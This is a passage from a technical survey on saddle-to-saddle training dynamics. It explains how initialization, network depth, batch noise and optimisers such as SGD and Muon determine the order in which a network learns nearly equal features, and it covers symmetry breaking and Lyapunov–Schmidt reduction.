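Both papers allow the features to start at different values. In Berthier's version, feature i starts at Ci ε^(ki), where Ci and ki are constants and ε tends to zero. The limiting path depends on the exponents ki but not on the factors Ci. If we draw the initial weights for every seed from the same distribution and multiply them by α, the seeds differ only in the factors Ci, so in the limit the network learns the features in the same order for every seed.

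The order in which the network learns features can differ from their importance in the final solution. In one of Pesme and Flammarion's examples, the best solution gives the first feature a weight of −0.2 and the second a weight of 2. The network learns the first feature first, with a weight of +0.2, because that feature has the larger covariance with the output. When the network learns the second feature, the first one's weight returns to zero and later becomes negative. If two features have equal variances and positive strengths, the better one can't disappear this way, because its final weight is proportional to s1 − ρs2, which is positive.

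*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) extends the result to nonlinear models that depend on their weights through such products. Under further assumptions about the training path, each stage adds at most one new coordinate as α tends to zero. Pesme and Flammarion call these assumptions stronger than their own.

### What the limit leaves out

In the limit α → 0, a feature with any advantage appears first, and two exactly tied features appear together. The outcome doesn't depend on the seed in either case, so this limit leaves out the behavior that the tilted pitchfork is meant to explain. The seed matters when (δ/s) ln(1/α) is about 1 or less. The range of gaps δ that meets this condition shrinks to zero with α, but only logarithmically, so it is still wide at practical starting scales.

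A theorem about the first escape shows how slowly the order becomes clear. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, considered a two-layer linear network whose weights start at scale α. When the weights along the strongest direction reach a size of order 1, those along the other directions are still of order

α^(1 − s2/s1).

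The exponent follows from the growth rates. The strongest direction takes a time (1/s1) ln(1/α) to reach order 1, and in that time the next one grows from α to α · α^(−s2/s1). If the second feature is 5% weaker and the starting scale is 0.01, it grows to 0.79, only slightly behind the first. It grows to 0.50 at α = 10^(−6), and its value falls to 0.1 only at α = 10^(−20).

Rescaling time also makes the jumps look sharper than they are. For the circle and the square with α = 0.01, the two jumps are 0.50 rescaled units apart, or 2.3 ordinary units. The square takes about 2.7 ordinary units to rise from 10% to 90% of its value, so the network begins to learn the circle before it has finished learning the square, and the loss curve has no visible plateau between them.

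Berthier simulated four features with learned amounts starting at 10^(−8) and 10^(−20) (amplitudes of 10^(−4) and 10^(−10)). With the smaller start, the learned amounts followed the limiting staircase more closely. Pesme and Flammarion give no rate at which the real path approaches the limit, and in their experiments the agreement worsened quickly after each saddle. Their theorem gives the order the data favour, but not the probability that a network with a particular α follows that order.

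### Fully connected linear networks

In a fully connected network, every feature can use every hidden unit. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied such networks with any number of layers in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They fixed a random set of initial weights, multiplied it by α, and let α tend to zero. Their theorem concerns the first escape from zero. It assumes that the gradient at zero, viewed as a matrix from inputs to outputs, has a unique largest singular value. Under this assumption, the network leaves zero along the corresponding direction and behaves as if it had one hidden unit per layer. The random initial weights affect only how the network spreads that unit over its actual hidden units, which doesn't change its output.

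The data therefore determine the first exit. Jacot and colleagues prove this with probability 1 for networks with two or three layers and with probability at least ½ for deeper ones. For the deeper networks, they couldn't rule out that training gets stuck at zero or at a saddle connected to it, though they conjecture this never happens.

They also conjecture that the network visits further saddles, each adding to the rank of the learned map, until it reaches a minimum. In a simulation, a network with four layers of width 100 showed three plateaus while learning to reconstruct a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3. The proof stops at the second saddle because the network might approach it from a direction that would keep it from escaping as expected. Small random disturbances near the saddle could remove this difficulty. In deep networks, the loss also has a different shape around the second saddle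 than around zero.

These results require starting weights close to zero, and how close depends on the width of the network. Jacot and colleagues set the variance of each starting weight to w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers, and let w grow. If γ is greater than 1, the network starts close to a saddle and far from any minimum. It starts close to a minimum and far from every saddle if γ is less than 1, and training then goes to a nearby minimum without plateaus. A very wide network with weights of ordinary size may therefore never go through the sequence of saddles. Jacot and colleagues also trained four-layer networks of widths 10, 100 and 1,000 with ten seeds each. In every regime they tried, the loss curves of different seeds became more alike as the width increased.

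A fully connected linear network with a single output learns the two features together, so it does not choose between them. Zhang and colleagues note that its only saddle is at zero, because one hidden unit can represent any linear function with one output.

### Three or more layers with separate paths

Now give each feature its own chain of L weights. Assume that the layers are balanced, meaning that all the weights in one chain start at the same positive value wi(0). Gradient flow keeps them equal, so the learned amount is βi = wi^L. While the weights are small,

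dwi/dt = si wi^(L−1).

For L = 2 this gives exponential growth. For L of three or more, dividing by wi^(L−1) and integrating gives

1/wi(t)^(L−2) = 1/wi(0)^(L−2) − (L − 2) si t.

The right-hand side reaches zero at the *escape time*

ti = 1/((L − 2) si wi(0)^(L−2)).

The formula makes wi infinite at this time only because it ignores how the learned amount saturates. In the full equation, wi rises abruptly near ti and levels off at si^(1/L). Jacot and colleagues likewise found that the escape time of a fully connected network grows as ln(1/α) with two layers and as α^(−(L−2)) with more. For a strength of 1 and a starting weight of 0.01, the wait is 4.6 units of time with two layers, 100 with three and 5,000 with four.

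The better feature escapes first when t1 is smaller than t2, which means that

ln(s1/s2) > (L − 2) ln(w2(0)/w1(0)).

Multiplying both starting weights by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, so the starting scale has no effect on the outcome. In the two-layer race, a smaller start gives the better feature more time to use its faster growth. Here the growth rate of each chain, si wi^(L−2), depends on the weight itself, so at every scale a chain with a head start grows faster, which extends its head start.

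In the circle and square example, if the square's weight starts at 0.01, the circle's weight must start about 1.8 times as large for the circle to arrive first in a two-layer network. With three layers it must start only 1.14 times as large, and with four layers 1.07 times.

If the starting weights are the absolute values of independent draws from the same normal distribution, the probability that the better feature escapes first is

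P = (2/π) arctan((s1/s2)^(1/(L−2))).

For a small gap, this is about ½ + (1/π)(δ/s)/(L − 2). For two layers, ln(1/α) replaces 1/(L − 2). No published paper appears to give the formula for deeper networks, but it follows directly from the escape times. The table compares it with the two-layer race.

| Layers and starting scale | Gap 5% | Gap 10% | Gap 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, α = 10^(−6) | 70.4% | 84.3% | 96.0% |
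| Two layers, α = 0.01 | 57.3% | 64.2% | 75.9% |
| Three layers, any small α | 51.6% | 53.2% | 56.3% |
| Four layers, any small α | 50.8% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Six layers, any small α | 50.4% | 50.8% | 51.6% |

Balance between layers matters more in chains of three or more layers than in a two-layer path. With two layers, the mismatch between the weights shrinks while their common part grows, so the path soon behaves as if it had started balanced. In a deeper chain, all the weights stay near their starting values for most of the time before escape, so differences between layers still affect the escape time. These differences change the percentages in the table, but the outcome remains independent of α because multiplying every starting weight by the same number still multiplies every escape time by a common factor.

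The calculation also assumes that each chain starts with the correct sign. If the product of a balanced chain's weights is negative when the feature's strength is positive, the weights shrink towards zero and never escape. An unbalanced chain can recover after one of its weights crosses zero, but the delay is another way chance can affect the result.

Pesme and Flammarion mention two extensions of their theorem that appear to conflict with this. They say that constant factors in the starting weights don't affect the limit, and that deeper diagonal networks give the same result. The first holds for two layers, where a constant factor only adds a constant to ln(1/α), and the second holds when every feature starts at the same value. They can't be combined, because with three or more layers a factor Ci in the starting weight multiplies the escape time by Ci^(−(L−2)), however small α is.

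Depth also makes the order of learning much clearer. With three layers, equal starts at 0.01 and strengths near 1, a 5% advantage puts the better feature about 5 time units ahead, compared with 0.23 for two layers. Each feature takes only about 2 time units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. Gissin and colleagues found that deeper diagonal networks also have a stronger bias towards solutions with few active features. In a network of separate chains, each run can therefore show one feature clearly being learned first, even though the feature that comes first differs between seeds almost half the time. Someone who saw only one run could easily mistake the clear order for evidence that the data had determined it.

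With three layers and the weights for both the circle and the square starting at 0.01, the network learns the square at about t = 125 and the circle at about t = 175. If the circle's weights start at 0.012 instead, the network learns the circle first, at about t = 119, and the square about 12 time units later. The final weights are the same in both cases because, in this setup, learning one feature first doesn't permanently prevent the network from learning the other. As the previous section showed, adding weight decay can make such a temporary lead last when the network has at least three layers.

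### Why sharing weights changes the result

Jacot and colleagues prove that the data determine which exit training takes from the saddle in a three-layer fully connected network, while in three-layer chains the initialization can determine it even as α tends to zero. The difference comes from the number of stable exits.

Near zero, the loss of a linear network with L layers is approximately a constant minus a function H(w) of the weights. Doubling every weight multiplies H by 2^L. If φ(t) solves the resulting equation dw/dt = ∇H(w) from a start w0, then α φ(α^(L−2) t) solves it from the start αw0. A network with a smaller start therefore moves through the same sequence of directions, more slowly if L > 2, and gets further along it before the learned amounts saturate. As α tends to zero, the weights leave zero along whichever stable direction that sequence approaches. The data determine this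 direction if there is only one, apart from rearrangements of the hidden units, but if there are several, it also depends on the random start.

With separate chains, the logarithm of w1/w2 changes at the rate s1 w1^(L−2) − s2 w2^(L−2). At L = 2 the rate is δ, which is positive, so only the exit towards the better feature is stable. For larger L the rate is negative when w2 is large enough relative to w1, so the exit towards the worse feature is stable too.

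A fully connected network can move from one exit to the other by turning a hidden unit from one feature to the other. The simplest example has two inputs, two outputs and one unit in each hidden layer. Let bk be the weight from feature k into the first hidden unit, ak the weight from the last hidden unit to the output that feature k predicts, and c the common value of the L − 2 weights in between. Near zero,

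dak/dt = sk c^(L−2) bk and dbk/dt = sk c^(L−2) ak.

The factor c^(L−2) is the same for both features, so it speeds up or slows down their growth equally. Apart from this changing speed, the equations are the same as for two layers. By the time the weights are large, the logarithm of the ratio has therefore shifted by about (δ/s) ln(1/α) in favor of the better feature, whatever the depth.

Extra layers therefore strengthen the influence of the initial weights when each feature has its own weights in those layers, and leave the race condition roughly unchanged when the features share them. This result comes from a short derivation for one unit per layer. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues applies only in the limit where the starting scale goes to zero. In a wider network at a finite starting scale, the features may use partly different units in the middle layers, and the result could lie between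 the two cases.

### Nonlinear networks

Zhang and colleagues give the most general account of why nonlinear networks have such saddles. If a narrow network is at a fixed point, a wider one can reproduce it by copying an existing unit and splitting that unit's outgoing weight between the two copies. If some setting of the incoming weights makes a unit's response zero for every input, the wider network can instead give its extra units those weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. The result is again a fixed point, and under mild conditions it is a saddle. They also show that two units with identical weights stay identical under gradient flow, so a wide network can follow a path on which it behaves like a narrower one. These two results cover fully connected, convolutional and attention layers at any depth, but their analysis of which path the network takes covers only two-layer networks.

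That analysis distinguishes two mechanisms. When a hidden unit's response is linear in its incoming weights, all units turn towards the strongest direction in the data, so the data determine which direction the network takes as it leaves the saddle. When the response is quadratic, the unit that starts largest outgrows the others, so the initialisation determines which unit grows first. The simplest version is dv/dt = v², the same equation as for a three-layer chain of strength 1, in which the largest unit reaches order 1 while the others are still of order α. Linear self-attention, an attention layer without the softmax, belongs to this quadratic class.

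Simulations by Zhang and colleagues supported the distinction. When they made three strengths in the data equal, the intermediate plateaus disappeared in the linear network. In linear self-attention the plateaus became shorter but remained, because the random starting values still separated the units. Adding attention heads also shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting values then lie closer together. Widening the linear network had little effect.

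In the quadratic network, initialisation determines which unit grows, but the data can still determine which feature that unit uses. The weight uk from feature k into a unit with outgoing weight v obeys duk/dt = 2v λk uk, where λk acts as the feature's strength. All the features that the unit can use share the factor 2v, so this factor acts like c^(L−2) in the deep linear network. For two features with positive λ and a unit whose outgoing weight stays positive, the better feature again gains about (δ/s) ln(1/α), where s and δ are now the average and difference of the two λ's. If this gain is large, the data determine which feature the unit uses. If each unit can use only one feature, as in the separate chains, picking the unit also picks the feature.

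The theory has limits even for two-layer networks. A tanh unit is almost linear near zero, so the data determine the direction in which the network first leaves zero, but the state it then approaches is generally not a saddle. Zhang and colleagues think that two-layer tanh networks probably don't go from saddle to saddle. For units with a cubic or higher-order response, they conjecture that the unit that starts largest still outgrows the others, and a simulation of the cubic case was consistent with this.

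They also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units and starting weights of about 10^(−6) to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) The plateau between the two drops in loss was longer for pairs that are harder to tell apart. For the digits 3 and 5, the strengths that govern the first and second plateaus in the linear network are 4.62 and 1.38, compared with 4.20 and 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1. The experiment supports the link between strength and waiting time, but it doesn't measure how often changing the seed changes the order in which a network learns two nearly equal features.

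*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) describes the training of two-layer networks as alternating between two steps. Dormant units rotate to maximise a utility function until one of them activates, and then the active units adjust to reduce the loss. Kunin and colleagues prove that this procedure matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks as the starting scale goes to zero. In that limit, the data determine which feature the network learns. They also apply the procedure to quadratic networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock). These networks learn periodic components of the input in decreasing order of their coefficients, so the data again determine the order.

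Pesme and Flammarion list two-layer ReLU networks trained on mutually orthogonal inputs among the earlier cases of saddle-to-saddle learning. A short calculation shows that, while the weights are small, a unit's response to a training example changes only if the unit is active on that example, and the change has the sign of the unit's outgoing weight times the label. A unit whose outgoing weight stays positive therefore turns towards the positively labelled examples on which it started active, and its response to negatively labelled examples fades. The data determine the directions units can turn towards, and the initialization determines which of these each unit takes. Units that start active on all the examples of one sign grow fastest, so the data have more influence over the first exit in a wide network.

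Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the first escape in networks with many layers. In the optimal escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times every other. Deeper layers therefore tend to be closer to using a single direction, but the bound is weak because the guaranteed factor reaches 2 only at layer 16. They note that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence with deep linear ones, while experiments had already shown several plateaus in deep ReLU networks.

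The data and the architecture determine the optimal escape direction, but some starting weights may lead the network to escape in another direction. The scaling argument for H applies to ReLU networks without bias terms, because doubling all their weights multiplies the output by 2^L. Their escape time therefore grows as α^(−(L−2)) for three or more layers. If such a network has several stable escape directions, shrinking the starting weights won't make it more likely to escape in the optimal one.

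Weights in an attention layer can also escape at different speeds. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model in which some weight matrices have a linear growth term near zero, but the matrices that compute attention don't. Within a time proportional to ln(1/α), the first group settles into a rank-one pattern that depends on the data, while the attention weights are still of order α. The data therefore determine how the network first escapes the saddle.

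## Noise and optimisers during training

In gradient flow, the only randomness comes from the starting weights. Real training adds noise from random batches, and this noise can change which of two nearly equal features gets ahead. Many optimisers also rescale the gradient before using it, and some remove the multiplicative growth that the competition between the features depends on.

### Batch noise in the two-path model

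Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of B examples for each step. In the two-path model, if both weights of a path are zero, their gradients are zero for every batch. While the weights are small, one step with learning rate η multiplies the amplitude wi by 1 + ηgi, where gi is the batch average of the label times feature i and has mean si. Batch noise can therefore speed up or slow down a path's growth, but it can't move a path whose weights are both zero.

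Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derived the noise for fully connected linear networks with Gaussian inputs and aligned, balanced weights. For a mode of strength s and learned amount β in a network with L layers, the variance of the random change in β per unit of time is

(η/B) L² [2(s − β)² + σq²] β^(4(L−1)/L),

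where σq² is the variance of any noise in the labels. With two layers the last factor is β², so the standard deviation is proportional to β near zero. Without label noise, this variance peaks when the network has half learned the mode and vanishes when it has fully learned it. Relative to β, however, the noise is strongest at the start, and relative changes decide a race between growing weights.

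Let R = ln(β1/β2). Each step adds about 2η(g1 − g2) to R, so after K steps, or a time t = ηK, the tilt has shifted R by 2δt. The noise has added a variance of 4ηVt/B to R, so its standard deviation grows as √t. Here V is the variance across examples of the label times (x1 − x2). Noise that affects both features equally cancels out. For features that take the values +1 and −1, V = 2(1 − ρ) − δ², which is 0.87 for the square and the circle.

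If R starts with mean zero and standard deviation σR, the probability that the better feature is ahead at time t is

P = Φ( 2δt / √(σR² + 4ηVt/B) ).

No published paper appears to give this formula. It applies only while the weights are small, and it assumes that the starting value of R is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for wide paths. With N hidden units per path, σR is about 2/√N when N is large, and it is π when N is 1.

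With a 5% gap, an average strength of 0.75 and a starting scale of 0.01, the wait is about 6.1 units of time. With 100 units per path, batch noise at η = 0.01 lowers the earlier figure of 99% to 98% with batches of 32 and to 82% with single examples. With one unit per path, the starting weights vary so much that the figure stays at about 57%.

A longer wait can help or hurt the better feature, depending on why the wait is longer. A smaller starting scale helps, because the tilt's contribution grows faster than the noise. In the example with 100 units and single-example batches, reducing α from 0.01 to 10^(−6) raises P from 82% to 95%. But if the wait is longer because both features are weaker, with the same relative gap, 2δt stays the same while the noise has more time to accumulate. Halving both strengths in that example lowers P from 82% to 69%. A smaller learning rate also helps the better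 feature, because it reduces the noise, although it takes more steps to cover the same time t.

With the additive noise considered earlier, however, early pushes matter most, and their total effect levels off at D/r. Additive noise can also shorten the wait by pushing a path away from zero. Batch noise can't do this, and for the same reason it rarely restores a feature that competition has driven close to zero. Corlouer and colleagues cite a related result by Wang and Jacot, who found that SGD noise in deep linear networks doesn't allow jumps from lower-rank to higher-rank solutions, whereas noise of constant size does.

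Batch noise matters less in separate chains with three or more layers. Each chain escapes once its accumulated growth, the sum of ηgi over the steps, reaches 1/((L − 2) wi(0)^(L−2)). A smaller starting value raises this threshold and lengthens the wait T before escape in proportion. The tilt's contribution and the difference between the two thresholds both grow as T, but the accumulated noise grows only as √T. In the earlier three-layer example, where the circle starts at 0.012 and the square at 0.01, the circle escapes about 6 time units earlier. Even with single-example batches at η = 0.01, noise changes that lead by only about one time unit.

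The simulations by Corlouer and colleagues included a six-layer network with five target strengths. SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, from strongest to weakest, but more slowly. These results support the general picture for modes of clearly different strength, but the probabilities for near-ties come only from the derivation above.

### Muon and parallel learning

Muon is a recent optimiser used to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. It sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1, so weak and strong directions receive steps of the same size. Theoretical work usually studies spectral descent, a simplified version without momentum.

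In the two-path model with one hidden unit per path, each weight is a one-by-one matrix, so spectral descent uses only the sign of its gradient. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, give the equations for this case. With full batches and small positive weights, they become

dw1/dt = 1 and dw2/dt = 1,

until each path reaches its target, wi = √si. Under gradient flow the rates would be s1w1 and s2w2. Spectral descent removes both factors, so the better feature no longer grows faster, and neither does a path that starts with larger weights. The difference w1 − w2 keeps its starting value until one path reaches its target. In the terms of the tilted pitchfork, both h and r are zero during this phase.

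The weaker feature then finishes first because its target is smaller. For strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 and very small starting weights, the network fully learns the weaker feature at t = 0.77 and the stronger one at t = 0.84. At t = 0.77 it has learned each feature to a strength of 0.6, so it never relies mainly on the weaker one.

Rhee and colleagues support their account with calculations and simulations rather than full proofs. The equations apply only once the weight matrices have aligned with each other and with the target, which happens earlier when the starting weights are smaller. If the learning rate is too large, a path whose two weights start with opposite signs can bounce back and forth across zero for a long time, so the seed can still cause a delay.

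Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, present the same contrast for linear networks and credit the spectral-descent result to Vasudeva and colleagues. Dragutinović and colleagues extend the contrast to linear attention, where gradient flow learns one attention head at a time. Under spectral descent, all heads grow at the same rate, so the head that starts largest no longer outgrows the others.

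They also trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, adding to each image a bright pixel whose position identified the digit. Both features predicted the label perfectly in training. On test images where the two disagreed, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, while the one trained with full Muon followed the pixel more often. When the pixel was dim, networks trained with SGD relied on it less than those trained with Muon, but when it was bright they relied on it more. The optimiser can therefore change which feature a network prefers, even on identical data. The experiment varies how easy the pixel is to use, so it doesn't show how often chance decides between features that are equally easy and nearly equally predictive.

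### How small batches restore the order

*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) found that small-batch noise can make Muon once again learn the stronger features first. The sign of a noisy gradient is wrong more often when the true gradient is small compared with the noise, so the average step again depends on the size of the gradient.

In the example of the square and the circle, the direction of a path's step near zero depends on whether its feature is right for most of the batch. The average growth rate is the probability of a step in the right direction minus the probability of a step in the wrong one.

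| Batch size | Growth rate, square | Growth rate, circle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.879 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.947 | 0.036 |
| 11 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

With single examples, each feature's growth rate equals its strength, so the rates differ by the full predictive gap. With batches of 11, almost every step goes in the right direction for both features, so they grow at nearly the same rate.

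Jacobs and Burkholz derived a general version for Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to the loss. When the noise is strong, the average growth of a two-layer path, in suitable units of time, is

dβ/dt = √β (s − β), or equivalently dw/dt = ½(s − w²).

Near zero, each weight therefore grows at a constant rate proportional to the strength of its feature. The gap makes w1 − w2 change at a constant rate of δ/2, and nothing amplifies the starting difference. With L layers, their formula gives dw/dt = (s − β)/L, so the same holds at any depth. Separate chains of three or more layers should therefore usually learn the better feature first under small-batch spectral descent if they start from small weights, whereas under gradient flow they choose between nearly equal features almost at random.

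This prediction holds only when the learning rate is small, because each step has a fixed size and its random part doesn't vanish at zero. With single-example batches, the tilt puts the square's weight 0.08 ahead of the circle's by t = 0.8. Random steps spread that difference by about 0.08 when η = 0.01, and by about 0.03 when η = 0.001. In spectral descent, batch noise therefore restores the tilt but also adds random variation that can counteract it.

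In their main experiment, Jacobs and Burkholz trained a two-layer linear network to recover a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 5. Full-batch Muon learned the five modes together, while Muon with one example per step learned them in order. The result persisted when they added momentum or changed the learning rate. Their averaged equation predicts much weaker separation at depth two. They think this may be because the equation leaves out the low-rank structure of real batch noise. In simulations of the equation at depth 20, the modes appear clearly one after another.

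The evidence from larger networks is less direct. It comes from effective rank, which indicates how many directions a weight matrix uses substantially. An image transformer trained on ImageNet had a lower effective rank with smaller batches. In a 162-million-parameter language model, increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 raised the total effective rank by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate increased with the batch size. These results fit the theory, but they describe the weights at the end of training and don't show the order in which the networks learned features.

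### How long networks remember their starting weights

A choice made early in training could still disappear later. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether a trained network's accuracy depends on the scale of its starting weights. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using 25 starting scales and ten seeds for each setting. To measure memory, they averaged test accuracy over seeds at each scale, then subtracted the lowest average from the highest.

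With SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, average test accuracy fell from 85% at the smallest starting scale to 59% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points. Training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, so the starting scale still affected test accuracy after the networks had fitted the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. In the same setting, the spread was 4.3 points with the Adam optimiser and 4.0 with Muon.

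SGD also reduced the spread to 8.1 points when the learning rate was raised to 0.1, and to 0.3 points with a learning rate of 0.01 and strong weight decay. With a well-tuned standard recipe that combined a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the spread was zero and accuracy reached 94.2%.

Das and colleagues explain these differences with three measures of accumulated training. For K steps at a constant learning rate η, forgetting depends on η²K/B for noise from batches of size B, ληK for weight decay of strength λ, and ηK for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. They derived these expressions from small linear networks and use them only as a guide to the ResNet results.

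The first of these also appears in the race between two features. Since t = ηK, the variance that batch noise adds to R is 4V · η²K/B. For SGD with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, Das and colleagues put η²K/B at about 0.0007 after 300 epochs. In the two-path model with V = 0.87, batch noise of this size would spread R by about 0.05 over the whole run, compared with a starting spread of 0.2 for paths of 100 units. Under these settings, the starting weights would therefore add much more randomness to the race than the batches would.

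A network can keep an early choice between features even when its memory of the starting scale is low. If half the seeds led to the square and half to the circle at every scale, averaging over seeds would hide which feature each network chose. Test accuracy could also be almost the same for two nearly equal features.

Weight decay can have opposite effects on the two kinds of memory. It shrinks the differences between layers that gradient flow would preserve, which helps reduce the influence of the network's starting scale. But in separate chains of three or more layers, it can also make an early choice permanent.

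## Reducing a whole network to one variable

The path models give each feature its own weights, so the choice variable follows directly from two learned amounts. In most networks, the features share thousands or millions of weights, but one equation can still describe such a network near a state that loses stability in exactly one direction. The standard way to derive this equation is *Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction*.

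### The reduction step by step

The reduction starts from a state w0 in which the network uses both features equally and the gradient of the loss is zero. The Hessian at w0 is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The state is stable if all the eigenvalues are positive. As a control parameter such as the strength of weight decay changes, one eigenvalue may fall to zero while the others stay positive. Let v be the eigenvector for that eigenvalue.

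Any weights near w0 can be written as w0 + xv + z, where x is the distance moved along v and z is perpendicular to v. The loss curves upwards in all the perpendicular directions, so for each small x there is exactly one small z at which the gradient in those directions is zero. Substituting that z into the loss gives a function of x alone, V(x), which is the loss along a slightly curved path through weight space. Near w0, the points where V'(x) = 0 correspond to the equilibria of training for the whole network.

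The three-layer chains with weight decay provide a small example. With strength 0.75 and correlation 0.5, the equal state lost stability when weight decay reached 0.236 and both learned amounts were 0.25. Write the learned amounts near that state as 0.25 + m + u and 0.25 + m − u, so that u is the imbalance and m the shared change. Apart from a constant and smaller terms, the loss is

m² + 2.67 m u² − 2.07 u⁴.

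For a given u, the loss is lowest at m = −1.33u², where V = −3.85u⁴. Keeping m at zero would give −2.07u⁴, little more than half the true value.

Here the term is negative with or without the adjustment, but in other cases the adjustment can change its sign and therefore the type of pitchfork. V(x) is the lowest loss available at each x, so it is never higher than the loss on the straight line along v. The adjustment can therefore make a pitchfork subcritical when it looks supercritical along that line, but not the reverse.

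The reduction only finds resting states. One variable can describe how the network moves only if the other directions also settle much faster than x grows. In the equations for two competing features of equal strength, the total learned amount settles (c + 1)/(c − 1) times as fast as an imbalance grows. This ratio is 21 when c is 1.1, 5 when c is 1.5, and less than 2 when c is 4.

A network that trains from small weights starts near zero, where both features grow, rather than near the equal mixture. By the time their total strength has settled, one feature may already be much stronger than the other. The starting value of x in the reduced equation is therefore the imbalance at that point, not the imbalance in the initial weights.

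### The exchange symmetry

The symmetric pitchfork requires an operation T on the weights that swaps the roles of the two features and leaves the loss unchanged. T must also leave the equal state unchanged. If T reverses the direction v, then V(x) = V(−x), so the reduced equation has no constant or squared term. If T leaves v unchanged, the network gains or loses both features together along v, and the symmetry doesn't produce a fork between them.

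Such an operation exists only if some rearrangement of the weights has the same effect as exchanging the two features in the input, and the exchange leaves the joint distribution of the features and the label unchanged. For two separate linear paths under squared loss, equal variances and equal strengths are enough, but other losses can depend on the whole distribution.

Networks have many other symmetries that hold for every input. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists seven types, including exchanging two hidden units and reversing the signs of a tanh unit's weights. It proposes that breaking and restoring such symmetries causes the sudden jumps in training. In one of its experiments, the hidden units started almost identical, and the loss fell fastest around the times pairs of units became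 different.

Exchanging two hidden units leaves the output unchanged for every input, so no data set can break that symmetry. Exchanging two features usually changes the output on individual examples and preserves only the average loss, so a small difference in the data is enough to break the symmetry between them.

### What else tilts the fork

A predictive gap is one such difference, but there are others. Suppose that feature i has standard deviation di and that its path learns ki times as fast as normal, because the feature is easier or harder to extract. In the two-path model with small weights,

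d/dt ln(w1/w2) = k1 d1 s1 − k2 d2 s2.

When every difference is small and the d's and k's are close to 1, this is approximately

s [δ/s + ln(d1/d2) + ln(k1/k2)].

This formula comes from a short derivation, not a published result. It implies that a 5% advantage in scale or speed favors a feature as much as a 5% relative advantage in strength. With strengths of 0.8 for the square and 0.7 for the circle, the circle grows faster at the start if its path has more than a 14% advantage in scale or speed.

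These differences don't all last equally long. Let pi = di βi be the contribution of feature i to the output. Under squared loss it obeys

dpi/dt = 2 ki di pi (si − pi − ρpj).

Scale and speed multiply the whole right-hand side, so they affect how quickly the network learns a feature but not where its contribution settles. With weight decay, a difference in scale also affects the final state, because si becomes si − λ/di: a feature with a larger scale needs smaller weights and so incurs a smaller penalty. Cross-entropy on perfectly separable data is another exception, as Puli and colleagues' experiment with the large input showed.

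Measurement noise has the opposite timing. If two features have variance 1 and strength 0.7, adding independent noise of variance 0.2 to the second leaves its covariance with the label at 0.7, so both features grow equally fast at first. But its correlation with the label falls to 0.64, and the network eventually relies on it less. If the researcher rescales every input to variance 1 before training, the second feature is at a disadvantage from the start. Noise from random batches adds no separate tilt when the labels are ±1 and the features have the same scale, because its variance for a single example is 1 − s², which is the same for equally strong features.

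A small tilt cannot describe the asymmetry between two features when one is much easier to extract than the other. For example, if one feature needs a chain of two weights and the other a chain of three, the second takes about 22 times as long to escape from a starting weight of 0.01.

### Explicit and spontaneous breaking

Physicists distinguish *explicit* from *spontaneous* symmetry breaking. In explicit breaking, the objective itself stops being symmetric, as when a predictive gap between the two features breaks their exchange symmetry. In spontaneous breaking, the objective stays symmetric but the system settles in a less symmetric state, as when a training run settles on one branch of an untilted pitchfork.

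*Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) uses this distinction to analyse the two-path model with a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, which is equivalent to weight decay. The weights for feature i are zero when λ is above si. When λ is below si, the loss is lowest at ai = bi = ±√(si − λ).

For strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, the best solution therefore uses neither feature when λ is above 0.7, only the better one when λ is between 0.6 and 0.7, and both when λ is lower. The width of the middle range is the predictive gap δ, and within that range the data alone determine which feature the network uses. If the strengths were equal, this range would vanish and two directions would lose stability at the same λ, so Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction at zero would leave two variables.

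The order in which the features appear as λ decreases depends on both being penalised equally. If the penalty on the stronger feature's weights were 20% higher, its threshold would fall to 0.7/1.2 = 0.58, and the weaker feature would appear first. Ersoy and colleagues compare the order of appearance with the order in which features become detectable as noise in the data decreases. The two orders agree under a uniform penalty but can differ if the penalties are unequal.

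Their theory mainly concerns a different symmetry, which they call contingent. If the target depends only on the first feature, the weight on the second can change without affecting the error. Adding the second feature to the target removes this freedom and adds one direction in which the loss curves upwards at an exact fit. This explains how a new requirement constrains a network, but it doesn't describe swapping two rival features.

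### Interchangeable hidden units

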